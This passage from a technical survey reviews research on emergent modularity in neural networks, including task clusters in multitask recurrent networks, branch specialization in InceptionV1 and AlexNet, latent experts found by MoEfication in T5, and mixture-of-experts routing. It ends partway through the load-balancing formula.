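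### The effect of the activation function

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks to find out when clusters form. The networks covered every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, and four strengths each of L1 penalties on weights and on activity. They counted clusters only in networks that scored at least 90 percent on every task. The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or rectified tanh, which sets negative values of tanh to zero, had only two, the minimum.

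None of the plain recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the results for these activation functions come only from gated networks, which limits the comparison. Yang and colleagues did not establish what caused the difference.

Tanh networks may separate tasks along directions that don't line up with single units. For example, suppose a network has two units, u and v, and only u varies in task A and only v varies in task B, each with variance 4. If the units are replaced with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, both new units have a variance of 2 in both tasks, so the task-variance profiles show no specialization. But the two tasks still use separate directions, and later weights can recover u and v exactly.

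### Dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied the same kind of network by following how its activity changes over time. They simplified the stimulus inputs, which meant dropping five of the 20 tasks. The activities of all the units at any moment form a point in a high-dimensional space, and the network's weights and inputs determine where the point moves next. A fixed point is a location where the activity stays the same as long as the inputs don't change. A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement around fixed points that carries out a particular computation.

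For example, when a network has to remember a direction, its activity settles on a ring of fixed points after the stimulus disappears, and the position of the activity on the ring stores the direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the output weights can read out the stored direction. A network trained to respond either towards a remembered stimulus or away from it used different fixed points for the two tasks while the stimulus was present. After the stimulus disappeared, the network used the same ring for both tasks to store the direction of the response.

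To check whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues change the rule input from one task's value to the other's in steps of 0.05 and track the fixed points. If the relevant fixed point moves smoothly and keeps its stability, they conclude that the tasks share the motif. A sudden jump suggests separate motifs, but this is weaker evidence because another route between the two inputs might avoid the jump.

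They also calculated variance separately for each period of a task, such as stimulus, memory and response. In a softplus network, periods that required similar computations relied on similar clusters of units. Removing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. After this lesion, fixed points during the stimulus period hardly moved, but during the response period the ring no longer rotated far enough for the output to read it. This gives a mechanism for Yang and colleagues' lesion results, in which removing a cluster damages the tasks whose motif depends on it. However, clusters and motifs do not match perfectly. The cutoff between clusters was partly arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions shown, the researchers had to remove two neighbouring clusters together.

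The two accounts mostly describe the same networks at different levels. Yang and colleagues identify which units a group of tasks uses, while Driscoll and colleagues identify what the activity of those units does. The accounts differ over networks without unit clusters. Driscoll and colleagues found a similar pattern of relationships between task periods in tanh networks, and conclude that these networks contain clusters that are not aligned with single units. Similar relationships alone do not show that the parts are separable, but Saha and colleagues found double dissociation in tanh networks only after transforming the activation space, which supports the same conclusion.

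Driscoll and colleagues attribute the alignment in other networks to two constraints, non-negative activity and a penalty on large activity. They argue that computations that could interfere with each other need orthogonal directions. The activity patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though each uses both units. If activities cannot be negative, two patterns are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, so the computations need separate units.

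This explanation predicts clusters with rectified tanh, which is never negative, but the two studies disagree about that function:

| Activation function | Range | Clusters found by Yang and colleagues | Task variance concentrated in few units, according to Driscoll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | Positive, no upper limit | Usually more than five | Yes |
| ReLU | Zero or positive, no upper limit | Usually more than five | Not tested |
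| Rectified tanh | 0 to 1 | Usually two | Yes |
| Tanh | −1 to 1 | Usually two | No |

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that clustering depends on whether activity has an upper limit, while Driscoll and colleagues' suggest that it depends on whether activity can be negative. The studies used different measures, penalties and tasks, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree about rectified tanh.

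### Sharing without a shortage of units

A small network might share motifs only because it has too few units to keep tasks separate. Driscoll and colleagues therefore trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and found that these still shared motifs. The tasks use common outputs and often common inputs, so a network can share a memory without first learning to route data to it. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the two additions had separate inputs and outputs, and networks learned addition twice although one adder would have been enough. The two groups of units that select a modality also fit this pattern, since they receive separate inputs and come together only at the decision.

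Sharing also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on a delayed anti task and on a task of responding towards a remembered stimulus. They then froze everything except the rule input for a new task, which was to respond away from a remembered stimulus. The network learned it about as quickly and as well as one first trained on all 14 other tasks. When the earlier tasks lacked the anti operation, the network learned much more slowly or failed to learn. A fixed set of recurrent weights could therefore support a new combination of familiar operations.

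Later work has applied task variance to other tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained networks on five economic choice tasks and clustered their excitatory and inhibitory units separately. Every network had a cluster that was active in all five tasks and others whose activity varied mainly in one or two. The mix of shared and specialized units is therefore not limited to networks trained on the original 20 tasks.

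### Faces and objects

Vision networks can also develop separate parts for different tasks. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) trained a network both to recognise faces and to categorise objects. The network separated the two tasks, although its architecture didn't divide them. Removing the parts that mattered most for one task harmed that task more than the other.

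The face and object tasks use different images, so the separation could reflect differences in input more than differences in computation. Dobs and colleagues found that the degree of separation varied for other visual categories. According to an abstract of a talk on the work, published by World Wide, networks trained on objects and either food or cars separated the tasks less than networks trained on objects and faces. Food and cars also have their own images, so different images alone don't seem to produce the full separation. The features needed to tell faces apart may be less useful for other objects than those needed to recognise food or cars. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the pairs could also differ in difficulty or in the number of categories.

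### Do more tasks make the weights more modular?

The studies so far look for specialization in what units do. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, instead asked whether learning more tasks makes the connections more modular. They trained recurrent networks on different numbers of Yang and colleagues' tasks and calculated a directed version of the modularity score Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. The null model for this version preserves each unit's total incoming weight and total outgoing weight.

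The relationship between Q and the number of training tasks depended on network size. With 64 recurrent units, there was no clear relationship. With 25 or 16 units, networks trained on more tasks had higher Q, and at 16 units, networks trained on only three tasks scored well below the rest. Wu and Gu suggest that small networks become modular because this lets them reuse scarce units efficiently. But Q does not measure reuse, and the networks with 25 and 16 units also had trouble learning the tasks. Q might therefore rise when a network has too few units for its tasks, even if being more modular doesn't help it perform them.

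A second experiment compared two ways of building networks of 84 units with 800 connections, about 11 percent of those possible. Some networks had all 800 connections from the start, while others began with none and gained ten every 500 training batches. The growing networks ended up more modular under all three rules for placing connections, including random placement.

Growth could also raise Q by making the weights uneven. The earliest connections had about 40,000 batches of training and the latest at most a few hundred, so their weights may have differed greatly in size. Uneven weights can raise Q by chance, as the shuffle tests on image classifiers showed for the n-cut. Wu and Gu do not compare their scores with those of shuffled networks. That comparison would help to separate this effect from an arrangement that the tasks produced.

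*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2025) compares networks that learned one task, several tasks at once, or several tasks incrementally. Multitask networks were more modular than single-task ones, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Incremental learning gave the highest modularity, and networks trained this way still performed better than the others when the researchers selectively removed connections. This suggests that the modular structure is useful, but resistance to damage can also come from redundant connections, so the result does not show that separate modules perform separate tasks. Modular wiring can occur without strong specialization, as it did in Béna and Goodman's networks.

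### When single units specialize

In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi examine why single units specialize in some networks but not in others. In a context-dependent task, the correct response to a stimulus depends on a separate context signal, as when a network has to ignore one modality. Johnston and Fusi distinguish explicitly modular solutions, in which single units specialize, from implicitly modular ones, in which only combinations of units do. In the earlier two-unit example, u and v are explicitly modular, and their rotated versions are implicitly modular. A network can also learn an unstructured solution, with neither kind of specialization.

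The solution a network learns depends on both the task and the network's initial representational geometry, meaning how far apart its activity patterns are for different combinations of stimulus and context. Single units specialized only when the network started from a particular geometry. Two networks could therefore learn the same task equally well but differ in whether their units form clusters.

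Single-unit specialization is not necessary for flexible behaviour. Johnston and Fusi found that both modular solutions learned new tasks quickly and handled new stimuli without further training, because both represented the relevant variables in an abstract form that carries over between situations. They also found, in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, that learning several tasks produced such representations in feedforward networks. Modular geometries helped networks learn new contexts related to earlier ones, while less structured geometries helped them learn unrelated contexts. Mixed units can therefore help when future tasks have little in common with past ones.

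### Which tasks produce clusters

The number of tasks matters less than how they overlap. To compare two tasks, Yang and colleagues calculate each unit's fractional task variance,

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)).

A unit with variances of 3 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.5. Scores of 1 and −1 mean that the unit varies in only one of the tasks, and 0 means that it varies equally in both. In softplus networks, different pairs of tasks produced quite different patterns:

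| First task | Second task | Units involved |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the stronger stimulus | Respond away from a stimulus | Mostly separate |
| Choose the stronger stimulus | Make the same choice after a delay | All units in the first task also take part in the second, which has extra units |
| Choose by modality 1 | Choose by modality 1 while ignoring modality 2 | Overlapping, with no clear groups |
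| Choose by modality 1 while ignoring modality 2 | Choose by modality 2 while ignoring modality 1 | One group for each task and one for both |
| Respond if two categories match | Respond if they differ | Many separate, the rest mixed |

When Yang and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space, the distributions of scores changed clearly. Single units therefore separated these tasks differently from arbitrary directions, so measuring single units does not automatically produce these patterns. Driscoll and colleagues also found that task periods with similar computations shared clusters, while a few unusual periods, such as the immediate anti response, had their own clusters.

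The order of training also affects how units cluster. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the tasks in sequence, with or without a penalty for changing weights important to earlier tasks. Without the penalty, the two tasks that require ignoring a modality produced the three groups described above. With it, most units served both tasks, perhaps because the network had to build on existing connections. By contrast, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges* found high modularity in incrementally trained networks, but it measured how the weights divide, whereas Yang and colleagues measured which units vary in each task.

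Clusters of single units seem to form most readily in these recurrent networks when training mixes tasks that share some operations but differ in others, and when the units' activity cannot be negative. Multitask training does not reliably make the weights more modular, and the clearest increases occurred in networks with too little capacity for their tasks. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that their networks divide into motifs because the tasks divide into subtasks, though gradient descent may also contribute. Training on equally difficult tasks without common operations would help to separate these explanations.

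## Specialization in networks built with separate branches

The recurrent networks of Yang and colleagues formed specialized groups of units even though nothing in the architecture divided the units. Some vision networks instead have a layer split into branches, which work in parallel and cannot use one another's intermediate results until a later layer joins their outputs. The designer chooses the number and size of the branches but not what each one does, so researchers can examine the trained network to see which computations end up in the same branch.

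### Colour and curves

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that, in the first layer, one branch had learned black-and-white Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes at particular angles, while the other branch had learned to detect blurry patches of colour. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss, Goh and colleagues looked for similar divisions deeper in AlexNet and in other networks.

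The clearest cases of specialization come from InceptionV1, which has nine blocks of four branches each. The smallest branch in each block uses filters that cover 5 × 5 positions, while the others use smaller filters. In the layer mixed3a, the 5 × 5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish colour from black and white. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that respond to curves, circles, spirals and related shapes.

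If training scattered neurons at random, the first colour neuron would be in the branch with probability 32/256, the second with probability 31/255, and so on. Multiplying the nine fractions gives a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ that all nine colour neurons would be there, and the same calculation for the 30 curve neurons gives about 2 × 10⁻²³. These values are consistent with the limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ that Voss and colleagues report. They chose the categories after looking at the neurons, which makes such coincidences easier to find, but no realistic number of alternative categories could account for probabilities this small.

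The calculation assumes that each neuron's branch is independent of the others'. But detectors for curves at different angles are variants of one another. If something makes them form together, all 30 will share a branch, and the chance of it being this particular branch could be as high as one in five. The test therefore shows that related neurons gather in the same branch, but it doesn't identify the cause.

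Filter size is one possible reason for this specialization, since a larger filter can cover more of a curve. Voss and colleagues reply that the layers mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, yet the 5 × 5 branch has no curve neurons in mixed3a and no colour neurons in mixed3b. Filter size is therefore not the whole explanation, but it could still influence which features form in a branch.

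Specialization is much less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters there, each assigned to a branch, and say it is hard to be confident that these are not noise. They find clear specialization mostly where a branch is a small part of its layer.

Later researchers studied InceptionV1 again using sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as combinations of learned directions called features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that the share of a feature carried by the 5 × 5 branch in layer mixed3b ranged from nearly 0 to about 80 percent. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but many others were probably spread across branches. The complete separation of curve neurons is therefore not typical of everything the layer represents.

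*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that the 5 × 5 branches of two successive blocks both seem to specialize in the position or orientation of animals. All four branches join between these blocks, so the second 5 × 5 branch has no special connection to the first. Their similarity may be a sign that filter size affects what a branch specializes in.

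### The feedback loop

Voss and colleagues suggest that branches specialize through a feedback loop. If one branch happens to start with slightly better edge detectors in its first half, curve detectors form more easily in its second half than elsewhere, because they combine edges at neighbouring angles. Once a curve detector begins to form, improving the edge detectors in that branch lowers the loss further, so gradient descent strengthens them. More curve detectors can then form there more easily. This explanation is an intuition, since the article does not track a branch's features during training.

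Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derive a simpler form of this reinforcement for networks without activation functions. Each pathway multiplies the input by D weight matrices in turn, and the network adds the pathways' outputs. A feature here is a pattern that links inputs to outputs in the training data, and S is its strength. If pathway a has learned an amount Kₐ of the feature, and pₐ is the strength of the feature in its last layer, then in very wide networks

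τ dpₐ/dt = (pₐ² + 1)^((D−1)/2) × (S − Σ K),

where τ sets the speed of learning and the sum covers all pathways. The last bracket is the part of the feature that the network has yet to learn, and it is the same for every pathway. The first factor is larger for a pathway that is already ahead. If p is 1 in one pathway and 0.5 in another, the leader grows 1.26 times as fast when D is 2 and 4.1 times as fast when D is 7.

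In simulations with two pathways, features were split roughly evenly between them at D = 2, while at D = 7 each of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway. Which pathway got a feature depended on the random starting weights. Networks with ReLU or tanh followed the same trend. In this theory, each feature competes separately, so nothing draws related features into the same pathway. The theory explains why a feature concentrates in one pathway, but not why 30 curve neurons share a pathway or why AlexNet keeps separating colour from edges.

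### What gradient descent contributes

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied identical branches whose outputs add up to the network's output, so that only the random starting weights distinguish them. If branch k has output vₖ and the whole network has output f, the gradient of the loss L for a weight w in that branch is

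∂L/∂w = (∂vₖ/∂w) × (dL/df).

Each branch has its own first factor, but all branches share the second. When the branches together get a training example exactly right, the shared factor becomes zero and the example stops changing any of them. If one branch solves an example early, the others therefore learn little from that example.

Brokman and Gilboa also examine the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which shows how changing one weight alters the gradient with respect to another. With the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the correct output, the entry for a weight w in branch k and a weight u in branch l is (∂vₖ/∂w)(∂vₗ/∂u) for each example. This is zero if either branch's output is insensitive to its weight on that example. If it is zero for all such pairs on every example, the Hessian divides into one block per branch, and the branches learn independently.

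Brokman and Gilboa argue that trained networks come close to this state. Most examples are not fitted perfectly, so the shared factor is not zero, and the gradient can vanish only if the branch's own factor is mostly zero. This follows only if the gradient vanishes on every example separately, but training can also settle where the gradients from different examples cancel. Brokman and Gilboa present the resulting independence as a conjecture.

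Their experiments fit the conjecture. They trained 16 small branches on CIFAR-10, and the Hessian for the first-layer weights was almost block-diagonal. Some branches contributed to particular classes, and others contributed almost nothing. One branch gave its most confident outputs for close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another for pictures of their whole bodies. In an image generator with nine branches, different branches produced fur textures, whiskers or lighting. The researchers identified these roles by looking at the outputs and did not use a chance baseline like the one for InceptionV1.

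Adding branches does not guarantee that they will divide the work usefully. A later generator, described in *Additive Class Distinction Maps using Branched-GANs* (2023), needed two added penalties, one to stop branches from overlapping and another to stop a single branch from producing everything.

*What Matters in Branch Specialization* (2021) tested the causes more directly, using artificial images of striped patches. Networks with two branches predicted two properties of each patch, such as the angle and size of its stripes. The researchers then removed one branch at a time. The table gives the mean squared error on the angle task, where lower is better.

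| Branches | Training | Both branches | Better branch alone | Other branch alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and fully connected | Angle and colour together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Two identical convolutional | Angle and size together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Two identical convolutional | Switching tasks every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
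| Two identical convolutional | Switching tasks every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

In networks with one convolutional and one fully connected branch, the convolutional branch specialized in the angle task and the fully connected branch in the colour task in all ten runs. Identical branches usually specialized too, so specialization does not require different architectures, although a difference in architecture can determine which branch learns which task. Training in longer blocks on one task at a time spread both tasks across both branches. These networks also performed worse, so their lack of specialization may partly reflect incomplete learning.

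### Two modules with few connections

Béna and Goodman, in work first published in 2021, got a less favourable result with the two-module recurrent networks described earlier. The networks have to report one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other if one is odd and one is even. They also learn the reverse rule, which balances the task.

They measured specialization in three ways:

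- Probing trains a new network to identify each digit from the activity of one module.
- Ablation trains a readout on both modules, silences one of them and records how much worse the readout identifies each digit.
- Correlation tests how much more alike a module's states are when one of the digits stays the same.

Each measure is rescaled so that chance is 0 and the maximum is 1. A module's specialization is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialization F is half the absolute difference between the two modules' specializations. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 percent of the time and the other digit 55 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, F is 0.4. Even the ideal solution, in which each module passes on only one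 bit, would have an F of about 0.89 when measured by probing, because knowing whether the other digit is odd or even raises the chance of guessing it from 10 to 20 percent.

All three measures stayed low until structural modularity was almost at its maximum. The modularity score is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist, so it cannot exceed 0.5. With modules of 25 neurons, cutting the links in each direction from ten to one raises Q only from 0.484 to 0.498, even though it removes most of the modules' remaining capacity to communicate. Q therefore distinguishes poorly between networks in the range where specialization appears. The most sparsely linked networks also reached only about 60 percent accuracy, which Béna and Goodman describe as slightly above chance, so the networks that specialized strongly performed the task poorly.

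Specialization had no single threshold because it also depended on the data and the architecture. Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, since recognizing one digit gave information about the other. Drawing the two inputs from separate sets of letters increased specialization. The number of links between modules mattered most when each module received its own digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when one module was too small to recognize both digits.

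Specialization also changed while the network was running. In well-connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and it kept falling when the inputs were noisy. A module's specialization score therefore depends on when the researcher measures it.

These results seem to conflict with those from branched vision networks, where branches specialize even though they share an input and have capacity to spare. One difference is that the branches in the vision networks cannot communicate before they join. Another is that Béna and Goodman chose the functions (the two digits) in advance, while Voss and colleagues and Brokman and Gilboa examined trained branches and then described what each branch did. Finding some function that separates two branches is easier than finding that a function chosen beforehand separates them.

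### Do ordinary networks have the same divisions?

Voss and colleagues suggest that branches expose groups that already exist in ordinary networks, with relatively weak connections between them. The division between colour and black-and-white edges reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have their first layers split in two, and when the training photographs come from Places, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Random starting weights alone would not produce the same grouping each time. But both collections contain natural photographs, so the images could explain the consistency even if unbranched networks have no corresponding groups. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the data to have this influence. Under its assumptions, learning about one part of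 the process that generates the data hardly interferes with learning about another if the parts are nearly independent.

Voss and colleagues found more direct evidence in the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the absolute values of the weights between these layers. SVD breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns, largest first, and each pattern gives every neuron a score. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places. The second largest seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with four branches would also divide by level of detail, and a small network built to test the prediction appeared to do so. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because the prediction came before the result, but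 it comes from only one network.

The SVD result is harder to interpret. Suppose a colour neuron and an edge neuron each have a weight of 4 to a neuron of their own kind in the next layer and a weight of 1 to a neuron of the other kind. The largest pattern in the SVD gives both neurons the same score, and only the second pattern separates them. This happens because the largest pattern in a table without negative numbers mainly reflects how strong each neuron's connections are overall. Subtracting the average weight of 2.5 first makes the separation the largest pattern. The article describes an SVD of the absolute weights, but its credits call the method PCA, which normally subtracts averages. If the averages were not subtracted, the colour result could mean only that colour neurons have stronger or weaker connections than the others.

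The article also doesn't compare the pattern with shuffled weights. When Filan and colleagues made this comparison for whole ImageNet models, most were only slightly more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and the low n-cut of Inception-V3 came almost entirely from its built-in branches. Any hidden groups in ordinary networks must therefore be weak by that measure, although the first two layers could be an exception. So far, there is stronger evidence that the data shapes branched and unbranched networks alike than that unbranched networks contain ready-made modules.

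To separate these possibilities, researchers could group the early neurons of many unbranched networks by their weights, then delete the connections between groups. If the groups are real, this should do less damage than deleting the same amount of weight between random groups of matching size and strength. Features in the same group should also tend to share a branch when similar networks are trained with a split. The hypothesis would fail if the deletions did as much damage as random ones, or if branched networks consistently separated features that unbranched networks connect strongly.

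## Experts in language models, latent and routed

In the branched vision networks, every branch processes every image, but many language models contain experts, which are parts that run on only some of the text. Some models have built-in experts and a small component, called a router, that selects a few of them for each piece of text. Researchers have also searched ordinary models for latent experts, groups of neurons that tend to be active together even though the architecture doesn't group them.

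### Neurons in a feed-forward layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of the parameters. If x is the list of numbers for one token, a feed-forward layer computes, leaving out biases,

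FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ.

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, and its activation σ(wᵢ · x) determines how much of vᵢ it adds to the output. With ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, so skipping those neurons would not change the output.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, counted the active neurons in T5, a family of language models that use ReLU activations. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a particular task). In T5-Large (700 million parameters), 90 percent of inputs activated fewer than 5 percent of the neurons. In a version with three billion parameters, 80 percent of inputs activated fewer than 3 percent. An untrained model activates about half of its neurons, so this sparsity develops during training. Sparsity alone doesn't imply that a model has experts, because each token could activate a different mixture of neurons.

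### Splitting ordinary layers into experts

MoEfication (from MoE, "mixture of experts") divides each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons without changing any weights. T5-Large has 128 such groups per layer. Zhang and colleagues form the groups in two ways. One uses k-means with equal-sized clusters to group neurons by their incoming weights, because neurons with similar weights should respond to similar inputs. The other builds a graph from the neurons' activations on training examples. Whenever an input activates two neurons, the link between them grows by the product of their activations. A partitioning algorithm then divides the graph into groups with strong internal links.

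A small router network learns to predict the total activation in each group from the layer's input. The layer then runs only the groups with the highest predictions. The researchers also tested an ideal router, which computes every activation first and picks the groups with the highest totals. The ideal router saves no computation, but it shows how much accuracy the model loses through the learned router's mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent when T5-Large runs 20 percent of its feed-forward neurons.

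| Grouping | Router | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Reading (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layers | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Learned | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar weights | Ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar weights | Learned | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Co-activation | Learned | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

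With a learned router, the model keeps 97 to 99 percent of its original accuracy using co-activation groups and 92 to 98 percent using random groups, so grouping by co-activation adds only 1.3 to 4 percentage points. With the ideal router, random groups come within about 2 points of the full model, probably because a few large activations dominate each layer's output and the best fifth of the groups contains most of them however the neurons are grouped. Only the difference from random groups is therefore evidence of latent experts, since the high accuracy is mainly evidence of sparsity.

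A cruder router, which represents each group by the incoming weights of one randomly chosen neuron, gives a larger difference. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, this router reached 68.5 percent accuracy with co-activation groups and 36.3 percent with random ones, so one neuron predicts the activity of its co-activation group fairly well. Groups of neurons with similar weights scored only 36.4 percent, even though one member should represent such a group especially well.

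Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to maintain performance. The three-billion-parameter T5 kept nearly 98 percent of its performance on SST-2 and MNLI with 10 percent of its neurons, while the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, needed 30 to 40 percent. When the smallest model ran a fifth of its groups on each SST-2 input, some groups ran on more than 80 percent of inputs and others on fewer than 10 percent. The inputs to the rarely used groups resembled one another, which suggests that these groups had narrower roles, but this test covered only one task.

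### Neurons with related functions

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether neurons with similar functions gather in the same groups. They divided each feed-forward layer of T5 into 16 groups using MoEfication and also studied a Switch Transformer, which has 16 built-in experts in every second layer.

They used 576 yes-or-no questions, which they call sub-functions. Of these, 529 are about which of two senses a word has, 39 are about whether a statement of fact is correct, and eight come from language tasks such as judging sentiment. They recorded each neuron's highest activation on each text and measured how well these values separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. For each sub-function, they counted the top 1 percent of neurons in a layer as specialists.

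A group counts as functional if it contains more specialists than chance would produce, with a p-value below 0.001. Its modularization degree is the number of specialists it contains divided by the number it would contain if they were spread evenly. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 groups, and each of the eight task sub-functions has 32 specialists. That makes 256 specialists in total, or an average of 16 per group, so a group with 48 specialists has a degree of 3. The table shows the percentage of functional groups in trained models, with the average degree in brackets. The degree counts as zero where no group is functional.

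| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Random | 25.2 (1.20) | 6.1 (1.03) | 0.7 (0.22) |
| T5 | MoEfication | 33.8 (2.00) | 21.4 (2.69) | 12.0 (3.28) |
| Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6 (1.04) | 5.2 (0.65) | 0.3 (0.07) |
| Switch Transformer | Built-in experts | 35.4 (1.49) | 26.0 (1.56) | 21.9 (1.60) |

If the p-values were accurate, only about 0.1 percent of random groups would pass, but for word senses about a quarter do. The test treats the sub-functions as independent, but a neuron that separates one pair of senses often separates others too. A random group with a few such neurons therefore contains many specialists. Compared with random groups, MoEfication raises the share of functional groups in T5 by 9 points for word senses, 15 for facts and 11 for tasks. Part of this increase follows from the method, which groups neurons that respond alike,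 because such neurons tend to specialize in the same sub-functions. This does not apply to the Switch Transformer's experts, which existed before training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the groups matter by adding noise to T5's activations, this time with 96 groups per layer. Disturbing the 10 percent of groups in the last four layers that best predicted the tasks lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about chance. Noise in whole groups did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons once it covered more than 6 percent of the neurons. The researchers conclude that neurons in a group cooperate, but they did not compare these groups with randomly chosen MoEfication groups, so disturbing any neurons that fire together might be unusually harmful. The damage also extended to five tasks that they had not used to choose the groups, which suggests that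 the groups are generally important more than specialized.

With its last four layers restricted to the functional experts for a task, the Switch Transformer averaged 74.45 on seven tasks after fine-tuning. It averaged 72.78 when restricted to an equal number of other experts and 73.23 without restrictions. The functional experts did better, but the others could almost replace them after fine-tuning.

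The groups seem to form early. Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch and ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted each sub-function. The correlation between rankings at successive checkpoints reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training for groups, compared with about 75 percent for single neurons. Averaging over many neurons does not fully explain this difference. It reduces noise, which would make any groups appear to settle sooner, but random groups settled more slowly than the real ones.

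### Models without ReLU

Both studies depend on ReLU, which most recent language models no longer use. *Prox* (2026) describes the more common design, SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of incoming weights, uᵢ and gᵢ, and its activation is

(uᵢ · x) × SiLU(gᵢ · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For z = −3, SiLU returns −0.14 and ReLU returns 0. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that functions like SiLU shrink small inputs without setting them to zero. A SwiGLU activation can also be strongly negative and affect the output, so a router that predicts the sum of positive activations would not count it.

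*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8 percent of activations were exactly zero with ReLU, but only 0.0002 percent were with SiLU. Switching from SiLU to ReLU late in training raised the share of zeros to 79.9 percent, but the resulting model was not competitive. In the ReLU model, many neurons had incoming weights close to zero, so some of the sparsity came from neurons that had practically stopped working rather than from neurons that respond selectively.

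The MoEfication study included one model without ReLU, BERT-Large, which uses a smooth function called GELU. The researchers replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps. Its accuracy on two tasks stayed within 0.4 points of the original, and it then kept 97 percent of its performance using 30 to 40 percent of its neurons. This shows that the model can be made sparse with little extra training and little loss of performance, but the groups of neurons belong to the modified model rather than the original.

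*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) measures sparsity differently, by removing weak activations until quality noticeably declines. By this standard, pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerate sparsity. But T5 also tolerated sparsity when its neurons were grouped at random, so this result is not evidence of experts. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 grouping test on SwiGLU models. The neuron communities described earlier in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that related neurons can be found in SwiGLU models too, though by a different method.

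### Routers and load balancing

In a mixture-of-experts model, several separate feed-forward networks replace one feed-forward layer. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model with eight experts in each of 32 layers. For each token, the router multiplies x by a weight matrix W to give every expert a score, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1:

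G(x) = Softmax(TopK(xW)), y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x).

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, y is the output of the layer, and experts outside the top k have weight zero. Softmax makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Mixtral uses k = 2. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the experts with those scores get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each token uses about 13 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters.

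Without further measures, a model tends to use a few experts and leave the others undertrained. *Switch Transformers* (2021) counters this with a load-balancing loss,

L = α E Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ,

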